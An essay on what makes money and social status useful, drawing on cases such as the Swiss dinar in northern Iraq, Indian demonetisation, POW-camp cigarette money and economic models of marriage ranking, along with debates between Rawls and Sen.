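Before the 1991 Gulf War, all of Iraq used dinar notes that the British firm De La Rue had printed from Swiss-made plates. Sanctions then cut off the supply, and Saddam Hussein's government printed cruder notes at home. In May 1993 the central bank announced that it was withdrawing the old 25-dinar notes. Holders had three weeks to exchange them according to *The institutions of monetary policy* (King, 2004), or six days according to the blog article *Disowned currency* (Moneyness, 2013). People in the Kurdish north, which the government no longer controlled, held about five-sevenths of the withdrawn notes. They could not exchange any of them because the government had closed the border.

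People in northern Iraq kept using the old notes, known as Swiss dinars, for ten years, even though the central bank had disowned them, no law made them legal tender, and nobody issued new ones. In the south, the face value of cash in circulation rose from 22 billion dinars at the end of 1991 to 584 billion four years later, and inflation averaged about 250% a year. By the time Saddam fell in 2003, one Swiss dinar was worth about 300 official dinars.

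Habit and a fixed supply could explain this. Moneyness objects that if unbacked paper was good enough, Kurdish businesses should have printed their own and made large profits. But almost nobody accepts a new note at first, whereas people already expected each other to take the old ones. Ritter's model also suggests what would have happened if every business had printed notes.

King puts more weight on hopes for the future. The Swiss dinar rose from about 18 to the dollar in May 2002 to about 6 in early May 2003, as an American invasion became likely and then took place. It tended to gain when traders raised the price of a contract that paid out if Saddam lost power by the end of June. Holders seem to have expected that a new authority would honour the notes. The new authority did, exchanging each Swiss dinar for 150 official dinars between October 2003 and January 2004.

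This is good evidence about why the notes tripled in value in a year, but weaker evidence about why shopkeepers took them in 1995. Still, even a faint hope of redemption may have been enough to make shopkeepers accept them. With the numbers from the search model, universal refusal is not an equilibrium if each holder has a 4% chance, per unit of time, of redeeming a note for a good they want.

The Kurdish north also had its own government. The regional authorities disliked the rise of the Swiss dinar and tried to talk it down, and Moneyness reports that they began to pay a larger share of their staff in dollars. That implies they had been paying some staff in Swiss dinars. Since they couldn't print the notes, they must also have been taking them in, so the currency still had a large user after it lost its issuer.

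Somalia lost more when looters emptied its central bank in 1991 and the state collapsed, yet Moneyness found Somali shillings still in circulation in 2013. Nobody controlled the supply, and faction leaders and businessmen had new notes printed abroad. By 2017, the International Monetary Fund estimated that about 98% of the notes in circulation were counterfeit, and a 1,000-shilling note was worth a few US cents. Forgery becomes pointless once a note buys little more than it costs to print and ship, and this put a crude limit on the quantity. Somalis used shillings for small purchases and dollars for large ones. Clan elders applied customary law to settle many of the disputes that would otherwise have gone to court.

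### A working state withdraws its notes

On 8 November 2016 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up about 86% of the country's cash by value. People could deposit them in banks until the end of the year, but the government needed months to print enough replacements.

*Cash and the Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) compares districts that received new notes quickly with districts that had to wait. Where the shortage was worse, economic activity fell relative to other districts, as measured by employment surveys and satellite images of night-time light, and people took up electronic payments faster. From these differences, the paper estimates that the policy lowered national output and employment by about 2 percentage points in the last quarter of 2016, and that the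 effect faded over the following months. The full loss may have been larger, because a comparison between districts misses any harm that affected all of them equally.

Factories, skills and tastes were the same on 9 November as the day before. Most people could still get credit for their old notes at a bank, but they lacked cash they could spend in shops. The loss suggests how much ordinary trade relies on people having a medium of exchange to hand, even when their wealth is safe.

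Old notes went out of use quickly in India but lasted a long time in northern Iraq because their holders had different options. An Indian could take a 500-rupee note to a bank, and every shopkeeper knew that the bank would soon stop accepting it. In Iraq, the closed border left Kurds with no better use for their old notes than to keep passing them to each other.

### When people leave a currency

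In Ukraine the state kept its currency legal and went on using it, but did not limit how much it issued. After the Soviet rouble zone broke up, the government issued coupons as currency and printed more of them to cover its spending. Inflation reached about 10,000% a year, and Ukrainians switched to dollars on a large scale. Craig and Waller, in *Dual-Currency Economies as Multiple-Payment Systems*, date both the inflation peak and the reform that introduced the hryvnia to 1994, but inflation peaked in 1993 and the hryvnia appeared in September 1996.

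This is hard to square with Knapp's theory. Ukraine's tax offices did not collect in dollars, and Craig and Waller point out that tax payments and legal restrictions can't explain why people voluntarily adopt a foreign state's paper. It fits Menger's theory better, since the dollar was easier to pass on without a loss. But that was partly because the American government kept the quantity of dollars under control, so Ukrainians were still relying on a state, though not their own.

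Once inflation had come down, Ukraine's government wanted people to accept the hryvnia, but after the coupons, people had little trust in its promises. One remedy was to ban payments in dollars and enforce the ban. *On the Launching of a New Currency* (Lotz and Rocheteau, 2002) shows that legal tender laws alone may not get a new currency accepted. The old currency can keep circulating if enforcement is weak and too few people start out with the new one.

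The government also made licences for currency exchange booths very easy to get. Booths opened all over Kyiv, and competition cut the gap between buying and selling prices to half a cent per dollar by June 1998. Anyone walking past could see from the rates in the windows whether the hryvnia was losing value, and could exchange it within minutes. Craig and Waller argue that this made people more willing to hold hryvnia. Their reasoning is plausible, because a seller risks less by accepting money that is easy to exchange. But they have no figures that separate the effect of the booths from that of the ban or of lower inflation.

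### What money can do without

| Support | Where it was missing | What happened | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by the issuer | Northern Iraq, 1993–2003 | Old notes circulated for ten years | A regional government's use of the notes, habit, and hope of redemption |
| Legal tender law | Northern Iraq; dollars in Ukraine | People used both currencies widely | Traders' expectations of each other |
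| Control of quantity | Ukraine, early 1990s | Many people left the coupons within a few years | Dollars |
| Control of quantity | Somalia, from 1991 | Shillings lasted more than 20 years but lost most of their value | The cost of printing more notes |
| Enforcement by a central state | Somalia, from 1991 | Trade in shillings and dollars continued | Clan elders and customary law |

Of the things a state can do to support money, passing a legal tender law seems to matter least. Money can also stay in use for a decade or more after its issuer is gone, but its quantity must be limited, though not necessarily by a policy. In Iraq, the limit came from the loss of a contract with a printer. For bitcoin, which no state launched, it comes from software that caps the supply at 21 million coins.

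None of these cases shows money working where nobody enforces property rights. Somalia came closest, but people there had other authorities to turn to. A currency can also survive and still lose much of its usefulness. A Somali with a sack of shillings could buy food but would have needed dollars for most large purchases.

The Swiss dinar and the Somali shilling also both came from a working state, and people were used to accepting them before that state disappeared. The Persian rulers had officials, advisers and the power to give orders, but they were trying to introduce money that nobody yet accepted. This fits the search model, in which people accept or refuse a money because they expect others to do the same. King observes that private monies have rarely competed with official ones, except where the official money was absent or very badly managed. A state therefore matters most when a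 currency is new. Later, it can do more harm by printing too much than by withdrawing its support.

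## What decides how much money can buy?

Even a currency that everyone accepts can buy only what people offer for it. In the second of the three towns, a seller was willing to take the coins, but they helped with only half of all goals because only B was for sale. More generally, suppose an agent can have A without money, and its coins will buy any one of k other things. If goals are drawn as before, the coins help with k/(k + 1) of them, and the average gain in utility is k/(2(k + 2)).

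| Things for sale (k) | Share of goals that benefit | Average gain in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.42 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.49 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few goods on sale. Removing one good out of a hundred hardly changes the average gain, although it may ruin the plans of anyone who wanted that good most. Shortages reduce the average more. If each good is in stock only 40% of the time and the buyer gets one attempt, a hundred goods bring an average gain of about 0.20, less than two goods that are always in stock. The formula is only a rough guide because it gives all goods the same weight, whether bread or yachts.

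### Spheres of exchange

In the 1950s the anthropologist Paul Bohannan described an economy in which custom limited what money could buy. He argued that before British rule began around 1900, the Tiv of Nigeria sorted goods into three ranked *spheres of exchange* and normally traded only within each one. The lowest sphere contained food and household goods, which people sold in small amounts at local markets. The middle sphere contained prestige goods such as cloth, cattle, slaves and copper bars. The highest sphere contained rights in people, especially women, whom groups of male kin exchanged in marriage.

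Copper bars worked as money in the middle sphere. People sometimes also used the bars to buy food or make a marriage payment (Truitt 2020, *Money*). But the Tiv admired someone who traded upward and thought it disgraceful to trade downward.

In a critique reprinted in Savage Minds' *Anthro Classics Online* (2010), the anthropologist Keith Hart gives a more practical reason why such trades were rare. Food rots and is heavy for its value, so a farmer would have struggled to accumulate enough peas to buy a slave even if nobody had disapproved. With British coins, anyone could sell food a little at a time, save the proceeds, buy prestige goods and arrange a marriage without the elders' help. Bride payments rose, traders trucked food away to bigger markets, and the elders cursed money.

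Coins reached the Tiv together with a colonial government, which set an official exchange rate between rods and coins. The abolition of slavery had also removed one of the main prestige goods. The Tiv case therefore can't show what coins would have done by themselves, although Bohannan blamed them for destroying the old order. Hart complains that Bohannan, and even some of his critics, ignored the politics behind these changes.

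Later historians also found far more trade in pre-colonial Africa than Bohannan had allowed for. He and the economist George Dalton had described markets like these as running on "pin-money". Guyer (1992), in *"Peripheral Markets" and the Purchase of Museum Collections in Early Colonial Equatorial Africa*, cites an estimate that five German and French companies shipped about 14 billion cowrie shells, a widely used currency, into Africa between 1851 and 1869. Yet Guyer's material is consistent with a narrower version of Bohannan's idea. In the early twentieth century, museum collectors along the Congo and Ubangi rivers bought canoes, charms, house posts and impressions of people's teeth, but they did not acquire offices, titles, land or rights in people. This is only weak evidence that nobody would have sold them, since a museum has little use for a chief's title.

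The Lele, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, used raffia cloth as currency, and its limits were almost the opposite of those on modern money. Graeber (2012), in *On social currencies and human economies*, retells the findings of Mary Douglas, who lived with the Lele in the 1950s. A man gave his wife 20 cloths when she had a child, and an adulterer paid the husband 50 or 100. But within a village, Douglas could not use cloth to get food or tools, and no amount of it could buy rights over a person. A Lele man needed cloth for most of the important events of his life, so it was useful for many goals even though it bought very few goods.

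Hart sees something similar in Britain, where a street trader will not get his son into Eton no matter how many oranges he sells. Parents need money for the fees, but the school must also accept the boy. Röschenthaler argues that societies generally have spheres of exchange, and that particular groups use them to justify their claims to prestigious goods. Tiv elders, who largely controlled the prestige goods, had the most to lose when a young farmer could save up for a marriage.

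### Money in a shortage economy

In the Soviet Union, buying a refrigerator with roubles was socially acceptable, but refrigerators were hard to find. The Hungarian economist János Kornai traced such shortages to the way socialist firms worked. In *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems* (1979), he explains that a firm trying to produce more can be held back by a lack of physical resources, a lack of buyers or the limits of its own budget. Firms in a market economy usually run out of buyers first, while those in a classical socialist economy ran out of materials and labour.

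Kornai links this to what he calls a *soft budget constraint*. If the state covers firms' losses, their managers have little reason to economise, so they order all the steel they can get, and steel stays short however much the mills produce. Households, unlike firms, had to live within their means, but state shops sold most goods at fixed prices, which did not rise when stocks ran low.

Suppose a shop receives 40 refrigerators, priced at 200 roubles each, and 100 families who can afford one put their names on a list. If the shop picks names at random, a family with 2,000 roubles has the same 40% chance as a family with 200. A family needs 200 roubles to have any chance, but more money doesn't improve its odds. A ration coupon has a similar effect, because a buyer needs the coupon as well as the money, and extra roubles can't replace the coupon unless somebody will sell one.

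A friend in the stockroom could help a family get goods that extra roubles could not buy. Russians called the use of such contacts *blat*. Ledeneva (1998), in *Russia's Economy of Favours*, describes it as a system of personal networks through which people obtained goods and services under rationing, and argues that it became vital both to the population and to the Soviet system itself. Blat also made money even less useful to people without contacts. If ten of the 100 families have a contact who puts a refrigerator aside for them, those ten are certain to get one, but the other 90 families are left with 30 refrigerators, so their chance falls to one in three.

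Russia freed most prices in January 1992. Goods returned to the shops, and people became short of roubles instead. Many began to charge money for favours that they would once have traded for other favours, and used their contacts to get money. Prices rose by roughly 2,500% that year, which wiped out most people's savings. Roubles could now buy almost anything on sale, but each rouble bought very little.

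### Kidneys, votes and offices

Law or morality forbids the sale of some things that are plentiful enough and have willing sellers. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the philosopher Michael Walzer called these *blocked exchanges* and listed fourteen of them, including the sale of people, political power, criminal justice and public offices. He worried that money would otherwise dominate everything else, because a rich person could buy office, acquittal and honours. One of his examples is the American Civil War draft of 1863, which let a man pay $300 to avoid serving. The rule helped to set off deadly riots in New York.

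In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), the economist Alvin Roth studied how such objections shape markets. He calls a transaction *repugnant* if some people want to make it and others want to prevent them. Kidneys are his main example. Most people can live with one kidney, and many patients would pay for one, but buying or selling an organ has been a crime in the United States since 1984.

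The ban on selling kidneys forces people to barter, which requires a double coincidence of wants, a problem that money normally solves. Suppose a woman wants to give her husband a kidney but her blood group is wrong for him, and another couple is in the same position. The couples can swap if each woman can donate to the other's husband. Roth helped to design exchanges that search for such swaps. If any given donor has a one in five chance of suiting any given stranger, two couples have a one in 25 chance of being able to swap. A register of 100 couples contains 4,950 possible pairings, of which about 198 would work on that assumption. Fewer would work in practice, because many couples join for the same reason, which is that the patient has blood group O and the donor does not. Hospitals usually perform the operations in a swap at the same time, because if one couple gave a kidney first, no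 court would force the other couple's donor to follow.

Money usually still helps people get things that cannot legally be sold. American transplant patients may join waiting lists in several regions if they can travel at short notice, which is easier with a private plane. Steve Jobs, who lived in California, received a liver in Tennessee in 2009. Buying a vote is a crime in the United States, but paying for advertisements that may change it is legal. What can be sold also varies by time and country. British army officers could buy their commissions until 1871, and Iran allows payment to kidney donors.

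By the arithmetic above, blocking a few exchanges out of hundreds barely reduces the average usefulness of money. But this calculation probably understates the effect of preventing the sale of votes and public offices, because whoever holds political power can change what everyone else's money will buy.

### Shares without control

An ordinary share in a company gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote. Someone who buys more than half the shares can normally choose the directors. But the company's founders can instead sell shares that carry a claim on profits and no vote.

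The AI company Anthropic did almost exactly this in the share structure it published on 26 October 2026, when it filed to go public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A. Each Class A share has one vote, but together these shares can never have more than 49.9% of the votes. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders, has the other 50.1% on almost every matter, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. Another single share lets a trust elect a majority of the board. Neither of these two shares pays anything. An investor who bought every Class A share would therefore own a large claim on Anthropic's profits and still lose a vote against the founders. In the filing, Anthropic warns Class A holders that they "generally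 will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

The arrangement has limits. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, it votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, and it disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Investors can also refuse to buy on these terms. Lichtenberg reports that large investors have opposed unequal voting for years but particularly want to own the technology companies that use it. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

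SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, used a more common design when it sold shares to the public. Musk's shares carry ten votes each, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), so he controls more than 80% of the votes with a claim on about 42% of the profits. In both companies, money buys a great deal of equity but little control, because the people who have control are not selling it.

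### Cigarettes in a prison camp

Even a powerful state's money can go unused if it buys little. R. A. Radford, an economist, spent part of the Second World War as a prisoner in Italy and Germany. In *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (1945), he reports that German Reichsmarks hardly circulated in the camps except to pay gambling debts, because the canteen sold very little for them. The prisoners still had plenty to trade, because the Red Cross sent parcels of food and cigarettes and not everyone wanted the same things.

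The prisoners began with barter. A non-smoker would give a friend his cigarettes in return for chocolate. Prices varied so much between huts that, according to one story, a padre set out with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes and came back with both, plus a whole food parcel. Within about a month, prisoners were quoting all prices in cigarettes. They put up notice boards for offers, and as prices became widely known, even non-smokers accepted cigarettes to spend later. A laundryman charged two cigarettes for a garment, and a good pastel portrait cost thirty.

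Most of this fits Menger's account, in which people adopt whatever good is easiest to pass on. But Berg (2013), in *Was "Cigarette-Money" in World War II POW Camps...*, doubts that the camp shows how such money originates. The prisoners had used money all their lives, and although Radford's market had no state currency in general use, it depended on the Red Cross to send everything they traded and on the guards to let it in.

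In the summer of 1944, the camp shop also issued paper money, called Bully Marks, to buy food for a restaurant, and backed every note with food. At first a Bully Mark was worth one cigarette, and people used both all over the camp. In August the Red Cross supplies fell by half. Prisoners no longer wanted to give up scarce food for notes that bought snacks and tea, and the Bully Mark fell to four-fifths of a cigarette and then lower. Soon only the restaurant would take it. The shop eventually paid every holder in full, in cups of coffee or prunes. The backing protected holders from default, but it did not ensure that they could spend the notes on other goods, such as jam.

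Cigarettes had limits too. Law and public opinion kept scarce Red Cross toilet articles out of trade, because the camp issued them only to prisoners who needed them. When the cigarettes ran out in early 1945, some laundries closed and others worked for pounds or Reichsmarks.

### The same sum in different hands

The benefit of having money depends on who has it as well as on what is for sale. Each prisoner received roughly the same rations and Red Cross supplies, yet several of the keenest smokers sold so much of their food that they became malnourished.

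In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that money is useful to nearly everyone. He counted income and wealth among the *primary goods*, which are things a rational person would want whatever else they wanted. The others include rights and liberties, opportunities, and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls needed such a list to compare people's shares in society without first deciding which way of life was best. A monk and a racing driver may value very different things, but each can do more of what they value with a larger share of these goods.

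Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods favour some plans over others. Wealth, for example, helps someone with private projects more than someone who hopes to live in a community where nobody cares about wealth. Rawls had pointed out in the book that nobody has to accept more than they want. The monk can turn down income, much as an agent in the three towns could ignore a free purse of coins, but this doesn't help a monk who minds living among rich people.

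The economist Amartya Sen raised a different difficulty in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*. People need different amounts of money to do the same things. Suppose two neighbours each have $30,000 a year, and one of them uses a wheelchair and spends $10,000 of it on equipment and help. Their incomes are equal by Rawls's measure. An extra $10,000 would cover the equipment and help, but if the local buses and public buildings have steps, the wheelchair user still can't go where the neighbour goes, and may not be able to buy the missing ramps at any price. Sen proposed comparing people's *capabilities* instead, meaning what they are able to do and be.

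Rawls replied in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) that he had always meant primary goods as a public standard for fair shares, not as a measure of how well a person's life was going. Citizens can check each other's incomes and legal rights much more easily than their capabilities. He also feared that ranking all capabilities would mean ranking ways of life, which he wanted the state to avoid. His theory starts with people whose abilities fall within a normal range and leaves illness and disability to later legislation, when a society knows how common they are and what care would cost. He thought adults could fairly take responsibility for their expensive tastes, which might apply to some of the smokers.

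This is a good defence of income as a standard for public policy. It is less convincing about disability, since postponing the question gives little guidance on how much to spend on ramps. But Sen's objection does little to show that money isn't generally useful. He denies only that equal sums do everyone equal good. Rawls's argument requires that each person do better with more money than with less, and the wheelchair user plainly would.

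The Soviet family with 2,000 roubles is a harder case for Rawls, because it was an ordinary family and its extra money did not help it get a refrigerator. Rawls could answer that he was writing about democracies with working markets. He did assume markets, even in the socialist version of a just society, and he also wanted laws to stop the rich from buying political influence. So when he claims that wealth serves any plan of life, he is already assuming institutions that put most goods on sale and keep a few things, such as political influence, off the market.

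## What makes status useful, and how does it depend on shared norms?

People with high status get some things that money can't buy. *Social Norms and Preferences* (Postlewaite, 2010) lists the best seat in church, a dinner invitation to the White House and a place on the board of an elite university. A large donation may help with any of these, but none is sold at a set price. *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1992) treats status as a ranking that determines how well people do outside the market. Status is more useful in societies that allocate more things by rank.

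### Respect, office and fear

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems able to help them reach their own goals. Because status depends on seeming able to help, a confident but incompetent person can have high status. A person may also have high status at work and low status at home, because colleagues and relatives value different things.

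A reputation for a particular trait is narrower than general status. An optician known for careful work will attract customers, but they may only care about the optician's opinion on lenses. If people also start asking for the optician's views on schools and local elections, the reputation has become more generally useful. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, point out that the best-known theory of prestige describes it as limited to a person's field in one place and as extending beyond it in another.

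Formal office gives people power, which Li, Chen and Blader (2016) define as control over valued resources. A supervisor who got the job through a relative can still dismiss staff who despise her. Researchers can easily confuse power with status. When one team asked Tsimane villagers in Bolivia to name the important men in their village, 72% of the nominations went to men with formal positions. Jiménez and Mesoudi object that asking about importance confuses power with prestige.

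*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes *prestige*, which is freely given deference, from *dominance*, which rests on force or the threat of it. It suggests that prestige evolved because people learn from each other. Someone who wants to hunt well gains by staying close to a good hunter, and can offer flattery and favours in return. Dominance depends much less on shared norms, since a robber with a knife can frighten a stranger. But it makes enemies, and *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) found that people in rural Colombia were more willing to punish neighbours they saw as dominant.

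### Why would anyone defer?

Sociologists sometimes say that status is valuable because it gives a person a claim to good treatment. Postlewaite (1997) replies in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences* that this does not explain why anyone would honour the claim. One reason is to learn from an expert, but people also defer to those who have nothing to teach them.

Suppose two dinner guests, Ann and Bea, want the same seat, which is worth 10 to either of them. If both insist, they quarrel and each loses 5. A guest who gives way gets 0. If both know that Ann ranks higher, Bea expects Ann to insist, so Bea does better to give way. Ann expects this, so she does better to insist. This works even if Bea doesn't admire Ann, and the opposite ranking would work just as well. But if each guest believes that she ranks higher, both insist and both lose. The ranking is useful only if they agree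 on it. *Hierarchy and Its Discontents* similarly reports that group members contribute less and perform worse when they disagree about status.

Newcomers can learn a ranking by watching who defers to whom. Henrich and Gil-White argue that people also use deference to decide whom to copy, so those who already receive it attract more, much as traders accept a coin because others do.

Bea gives up little by letting Ann have a chair. People will make larger sacrifices for rank only if they would lose more by ignoring it. Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite study such a case, using marriage as their example, and describe the model at length in their 1991 working paper.

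### Ranking by wealth

Each generation in the model has a very large number of men and women, who live for one period. They form couples, and each couple has a son and a daughter. Parents care only about their sons' welfare, and only sons inherit capital, k. Each woman has an amount j of something she can neither sell nor store, such as a talent, and women's values of j range evenly from 0 to 1. These differences between the sexes keep the mathematics manageable.

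A couple's capital produces Ak, where A is a number greater than 1. They consume c together and leave k′ to their son, so

c = Ak − k′.

Each of them has the utility

u(c) + j + β × (their son's utility),

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to the next generation. Rank does not appear in this formula. But all men would like a wife with a high j, all women would like a rich husband if nothing else were at stake, and nobody can buy a match. A couple forms only if both agree.

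If every son's match were certain in advance, parents would save until a little more saving cost them as much as it was worth to their son:

u′(c) = βA u′(c₁),

where c₁ is the son's consumption and u′ is the extra utility from a little more consumption.

Now suppose that women accept the richest man who proposes. The richest man marries the woman with the highest j, the next richest marries the next woman, and so on down. If m(k′) is the match that an inheritance of k′ secures, parents save until

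u′(c) = β[A u′(c₁) + m′(k′)].

The new term, m′(k′), is how much a slightly larger inheritance improves the son's match. It gives parents another reason to save. This reason is stronger when families have similar wealth, because a small increase in the inheritance then moves their son ahead of many rivals.

The working paper has a two-generation version in which all families start with the same capital and only the sons compete for matches. If u is the logarithm and β is 0.8, fathers save as follows.

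| Son's match (j) | Share of output his father saves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 1 | 85% |

A father whose son comes last saves 44%, just as he would without competition. All the fathers end up equally well off, because they began with the same capital and any of them could have copied any other. What a father loses by saving more therefore cancels out the whole benefit of a better match for his son. If couples were matched at random instead, every father would save 44% and could expect a match of 0.5 for his son. Each father would benefit as much from this change as from consuming about 50% more.

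When the model runs forever, all families except the lowest save more than they would without the competition, yet no family changes its place in the ranking. Cole and colleagues prove that this kind of equilibrium always exists in their model. It needs no punishments, because a woman who accepts the richest man is already doing what she wants, but people must be able to see how rich everyone is.

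### Ranking by birth

The same people could follow a different norm. In what Cole and colleagues call the aristocratic equilibrium, each family starts with a rank between 0 and 1, and a man is supposed to marry the woman whose j equals his rank. If he does, his son inherits the rank, but if he marries anyone else, the family's rank drops to zero permanently.

Suppose a woman with a j of 0.5 receives a proposal from a man who is richer than the one the norm prescribes. If she accepts, she will consume more, but her son and all his male descendants will have matches worth 0 instead of 0.5. After discounting, that loss comes to

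β × 0.5/(1 − β),

which is 2 if β is 0.8 and 9.5 if β is 0.95, on a scale where the best possible match is worth 1. She refuses unless his extra wealth is worth more than that to her and her descendants.

A man of rank i who marries a woman of higher rank j also gains once and then loses in every later generation. Leaving aside any change in wealth, he has no reason to marry her if i is at least (1 − β)j. With β at 0.8, a man whose rank is 0.2 or higher would turn down even the top-ranked woman. A man of lower rank would accept her because he has so little to lose.

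Parents here save exactly as much as they would if every match were certain in advance. A larger inheritance lets a son consume more, but it does not get him a better match. Cole and colleagues wanted to explain why some countries save more and grow faster than others. In their model, two societies can save and grow at different rates even if they have the same tastes, technology and initial wealth.

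The aristocratic norm requires more conditions than ranking by wealth does. People must care enough about later generations. In the last generation of the two-generation version, nobody has descendants to protect, so every woman takes the richest man and ranking by birth is impossible. There must also be a limit to how much utility anyone can get from consumption, or a rich enough suitor could always make up for the lost rank. This rules out the logarithm used in the table. Low-ranking men will break the rule if they can afford to. Cole and colleagues' proof therefore assumes that wealth is well spread out at the bottom, starting from zero, so that a man cannot save enough to tempt a woman above him.

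The norm could survive even if a family lost only a fixed share of its rank for a forbidden marriage, though people would have to be more patient. A family that saved far more than it should for many generations might become rich enough to ignore the norm.

The two norms can also exist side by side. Aristocrats may marry only among themselves and expel anyone who marries out, while everyone below them competes on wealth. Those below save more, so any family among them that starts with some wealth ends up richer than the aristocrats but still cannot marry into their group.

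High rank brings a better match under either norm, so status is useful in both societies. The norm determines whether a family can convert money into status. The value of status depends on what people allocate by rank. If all matches were worth nearly the same, high rank would bring almost no benefit, and the two societies would save almost equal amounts.

The model shows that both norms are consistent with self-interest, but it does not explain why a society has one rather than the other. Marriage is also a more convenient example than a theatre, which would be turning down money if it gave its best seats to people of high rank. A model of the theatre would have to explain why it did so.

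### How status differs from money

A person can hand over a coin, losing exactly what the recipient gains, but cannot hand over status, which Li and colleagues describe as mainly a property of the observers. *The Economics of Social Status*, an essay on the blog Melting Asphalt, argues that people can still spend status by trading some of it for money, favours or information. A famous chemist, for example, might endorse a doubtful company for a fee and lose respect as a result. She converts some of her status into money but does not transfer it to the company, because the company's investors decide for themselves how much her endorsement is worth. Status may also not carry over from one relationship to the next. In an experiment by Tedeschi and Arora, the effects of having been a "winner" disappeared when the winner was paired with a different "loser".

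Money can be counted and spent in small amounts, but status has no unit, so a knight can't trade part of his knighthood for a better table in a restaurant. *Understanding Status* (2014) describes one form of status, the basic respect that anyone can show to anyone else, as relatively intangible and hard to quantify. But using status doesn't always use it up. A knight who gets the better table because of his title keeps the title, while a diner who tips the waiter £50 for it has £50 less.

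People can store money for later use, though inflation may reduce its value and, unlike status, it can be stolen. Status lasts only as long as other people remember it and still care about whatever earned it. In the aristocratic equilibrium, a family can keep its rank for centuries but can also lose it through one marriage.

Money also works between strangers. The students who exchanged tokens for help did not need to know each other's past. But people can defer to someone's status only if they know who that person is or can see a sign of rank, such as a uniform. People can buy some of these signs. Postlewaite expects people to spend more on cars in large communities than in small ones, other things being equal, because neighbours in a small community already know who is rich.

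Everyone in a society can gain more goods at once, although doubling everyone's banknotes would tend to raise prices. But they can't all rise in rank, and in the model, families that try only cancel out each other's efforts. Respect is less restricted. Flynn and Xu (2022) challenge the common assumption that one member of a group can gain status only if another loses it. The players in a winning team may well all think more highly of each other than before. That helps if they want their teammates to listen to them, but it doesn't allow them all to be captain.

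### Do people want status for its own sake?

In Cole and colleagues' model, people care about rank only because of what it brings. Anderson and colleagues argue that real people have a more basic desire for it. They call a motive fundamental if it affects long-term well-being, drives many kinds of behaviour, does not derive from another motive, and appears in people of different cultures, ages and personalities. After reviewing studies from several disciplines, they conclude that the desire for status meets these criteria.

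In one set of studies, people with higher status among their friends, colleagues or neighbours reported greater well-being. The association was fairly strong, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45. Business students whose status rose when they left university for a job became happier, and those whose status fell became less happy. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted people's long-term positive and negative feelings better than meeting any other need the researchers measured.

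The review is less convincing on whether the desire for status derives from some other motive. Anderson and colleagues mainly test whether people want status in order to be liked, and find that status still matters after allowing for that. But they also write that high status brings influence, privileges and better access to scarce resources, so someone who wanted only those things would also be happier with more status.

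Loch, Yaziji and Langen describe a sharper test. If status were only a means to resources, people would stop seeking it once it no longer brought them any. *Status as a Valued Resource* (Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, 2004) reports such an experiment in five national cultures, and an earlier version of the paper gives details for 80 students at the University of Pennsylvania.

The students played in groups of four, and each received 30 cards. In the first stage, each player sent some cards to the experimenter, who mixed them together and drew one. Its owner went on alone to the second stage. The experimenter added blanks to that player's remaining cards to bring the total back to 30 and drew again. If the card was not a blank, the player won $20. A player who sent x cards, in a group that sent X altogether, therefore won the money with probability

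(x/X) × (30 − x)/30.

Sending more cards improved the chance of reaching the second stage but reduced the chance of winning there. If all four players care only about the money, the formula implies an equilibrium in which each sends about 13 cards.

In one version of the game, the experimenter also announced the winner of the first stage and encouraged the others to congratulate them. Nothing else changed, and no student played both versions.

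| | No announcement | Announcement and congratulations |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 16.68 cards | 19.70 cards |
| Women | 15.31 cards | 15.25 cards |
| All | 16.09 cards | 17.72 cards |

The overall difference of 1.6 cards was statistically significant, but it came entirely from the men. If every player sends the average number of cards, expected winnings fall from about $2.32 each to $2.05, so the students gave up only about 27 cents for a chance of applause. Huberman and colleagues found the same general result in all five cultures. The desire for status was stronger in cultures that scored higher on *power distance*, a measure of how far people accept unequal power.

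Postlewaite replies to this kind of evidence that an apparent taste for rank may come from what rank usually brings. He distinguishes *deep preferences*, for things people want regardless of how others respond, from *reduced-form preferences*, which take those responses into account. For example, he would rather stay at home and watch television than go to work, but he goes because his employer pays him only if he does. An observer might wrongly conclude that he prefers work to leisure. Similarly, a father who saves 85% of his output may look obsessed with rank when he only wants a good match for his son.

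This is a good answer to much of the evidence in Anderson and colleagues' review, but a weaker one to Huberman and colleagues' experiment, where the applause brought the players nothing and they parted afterwards. The students may have been following a habit from settings where recognition does bring benefits. Other experimenters tested whether habit alone kept people using money by giving players far too many tokens, but Huberman and colleagues' design has no similar check.

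Postlewaite accepts that people sometimes care about rank directly. He mentions the pleasure of beating the high score in a video game when nobody else will know, and he thinks evolution probably gave humans some concern for their standing. But he doubts that evolution made people want advanced degrees or the best clothes. Even someone born with a desire for rank has to learn what earns it locally, which varies between societies and over time. He derives the concern for rank from its benefits partly because a model that simply assumes people like rank cannot explain why they pursue it through wealth in one place and through birth in another.

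People can want status for its own sake as well as for what it helps them get. When they do, their eagerness to get it is a poor guide to how useful it is for their other goals. A player who cared only about the $20 would have had no use for the applause, and so would have sent about 13 cards in either version of the game.

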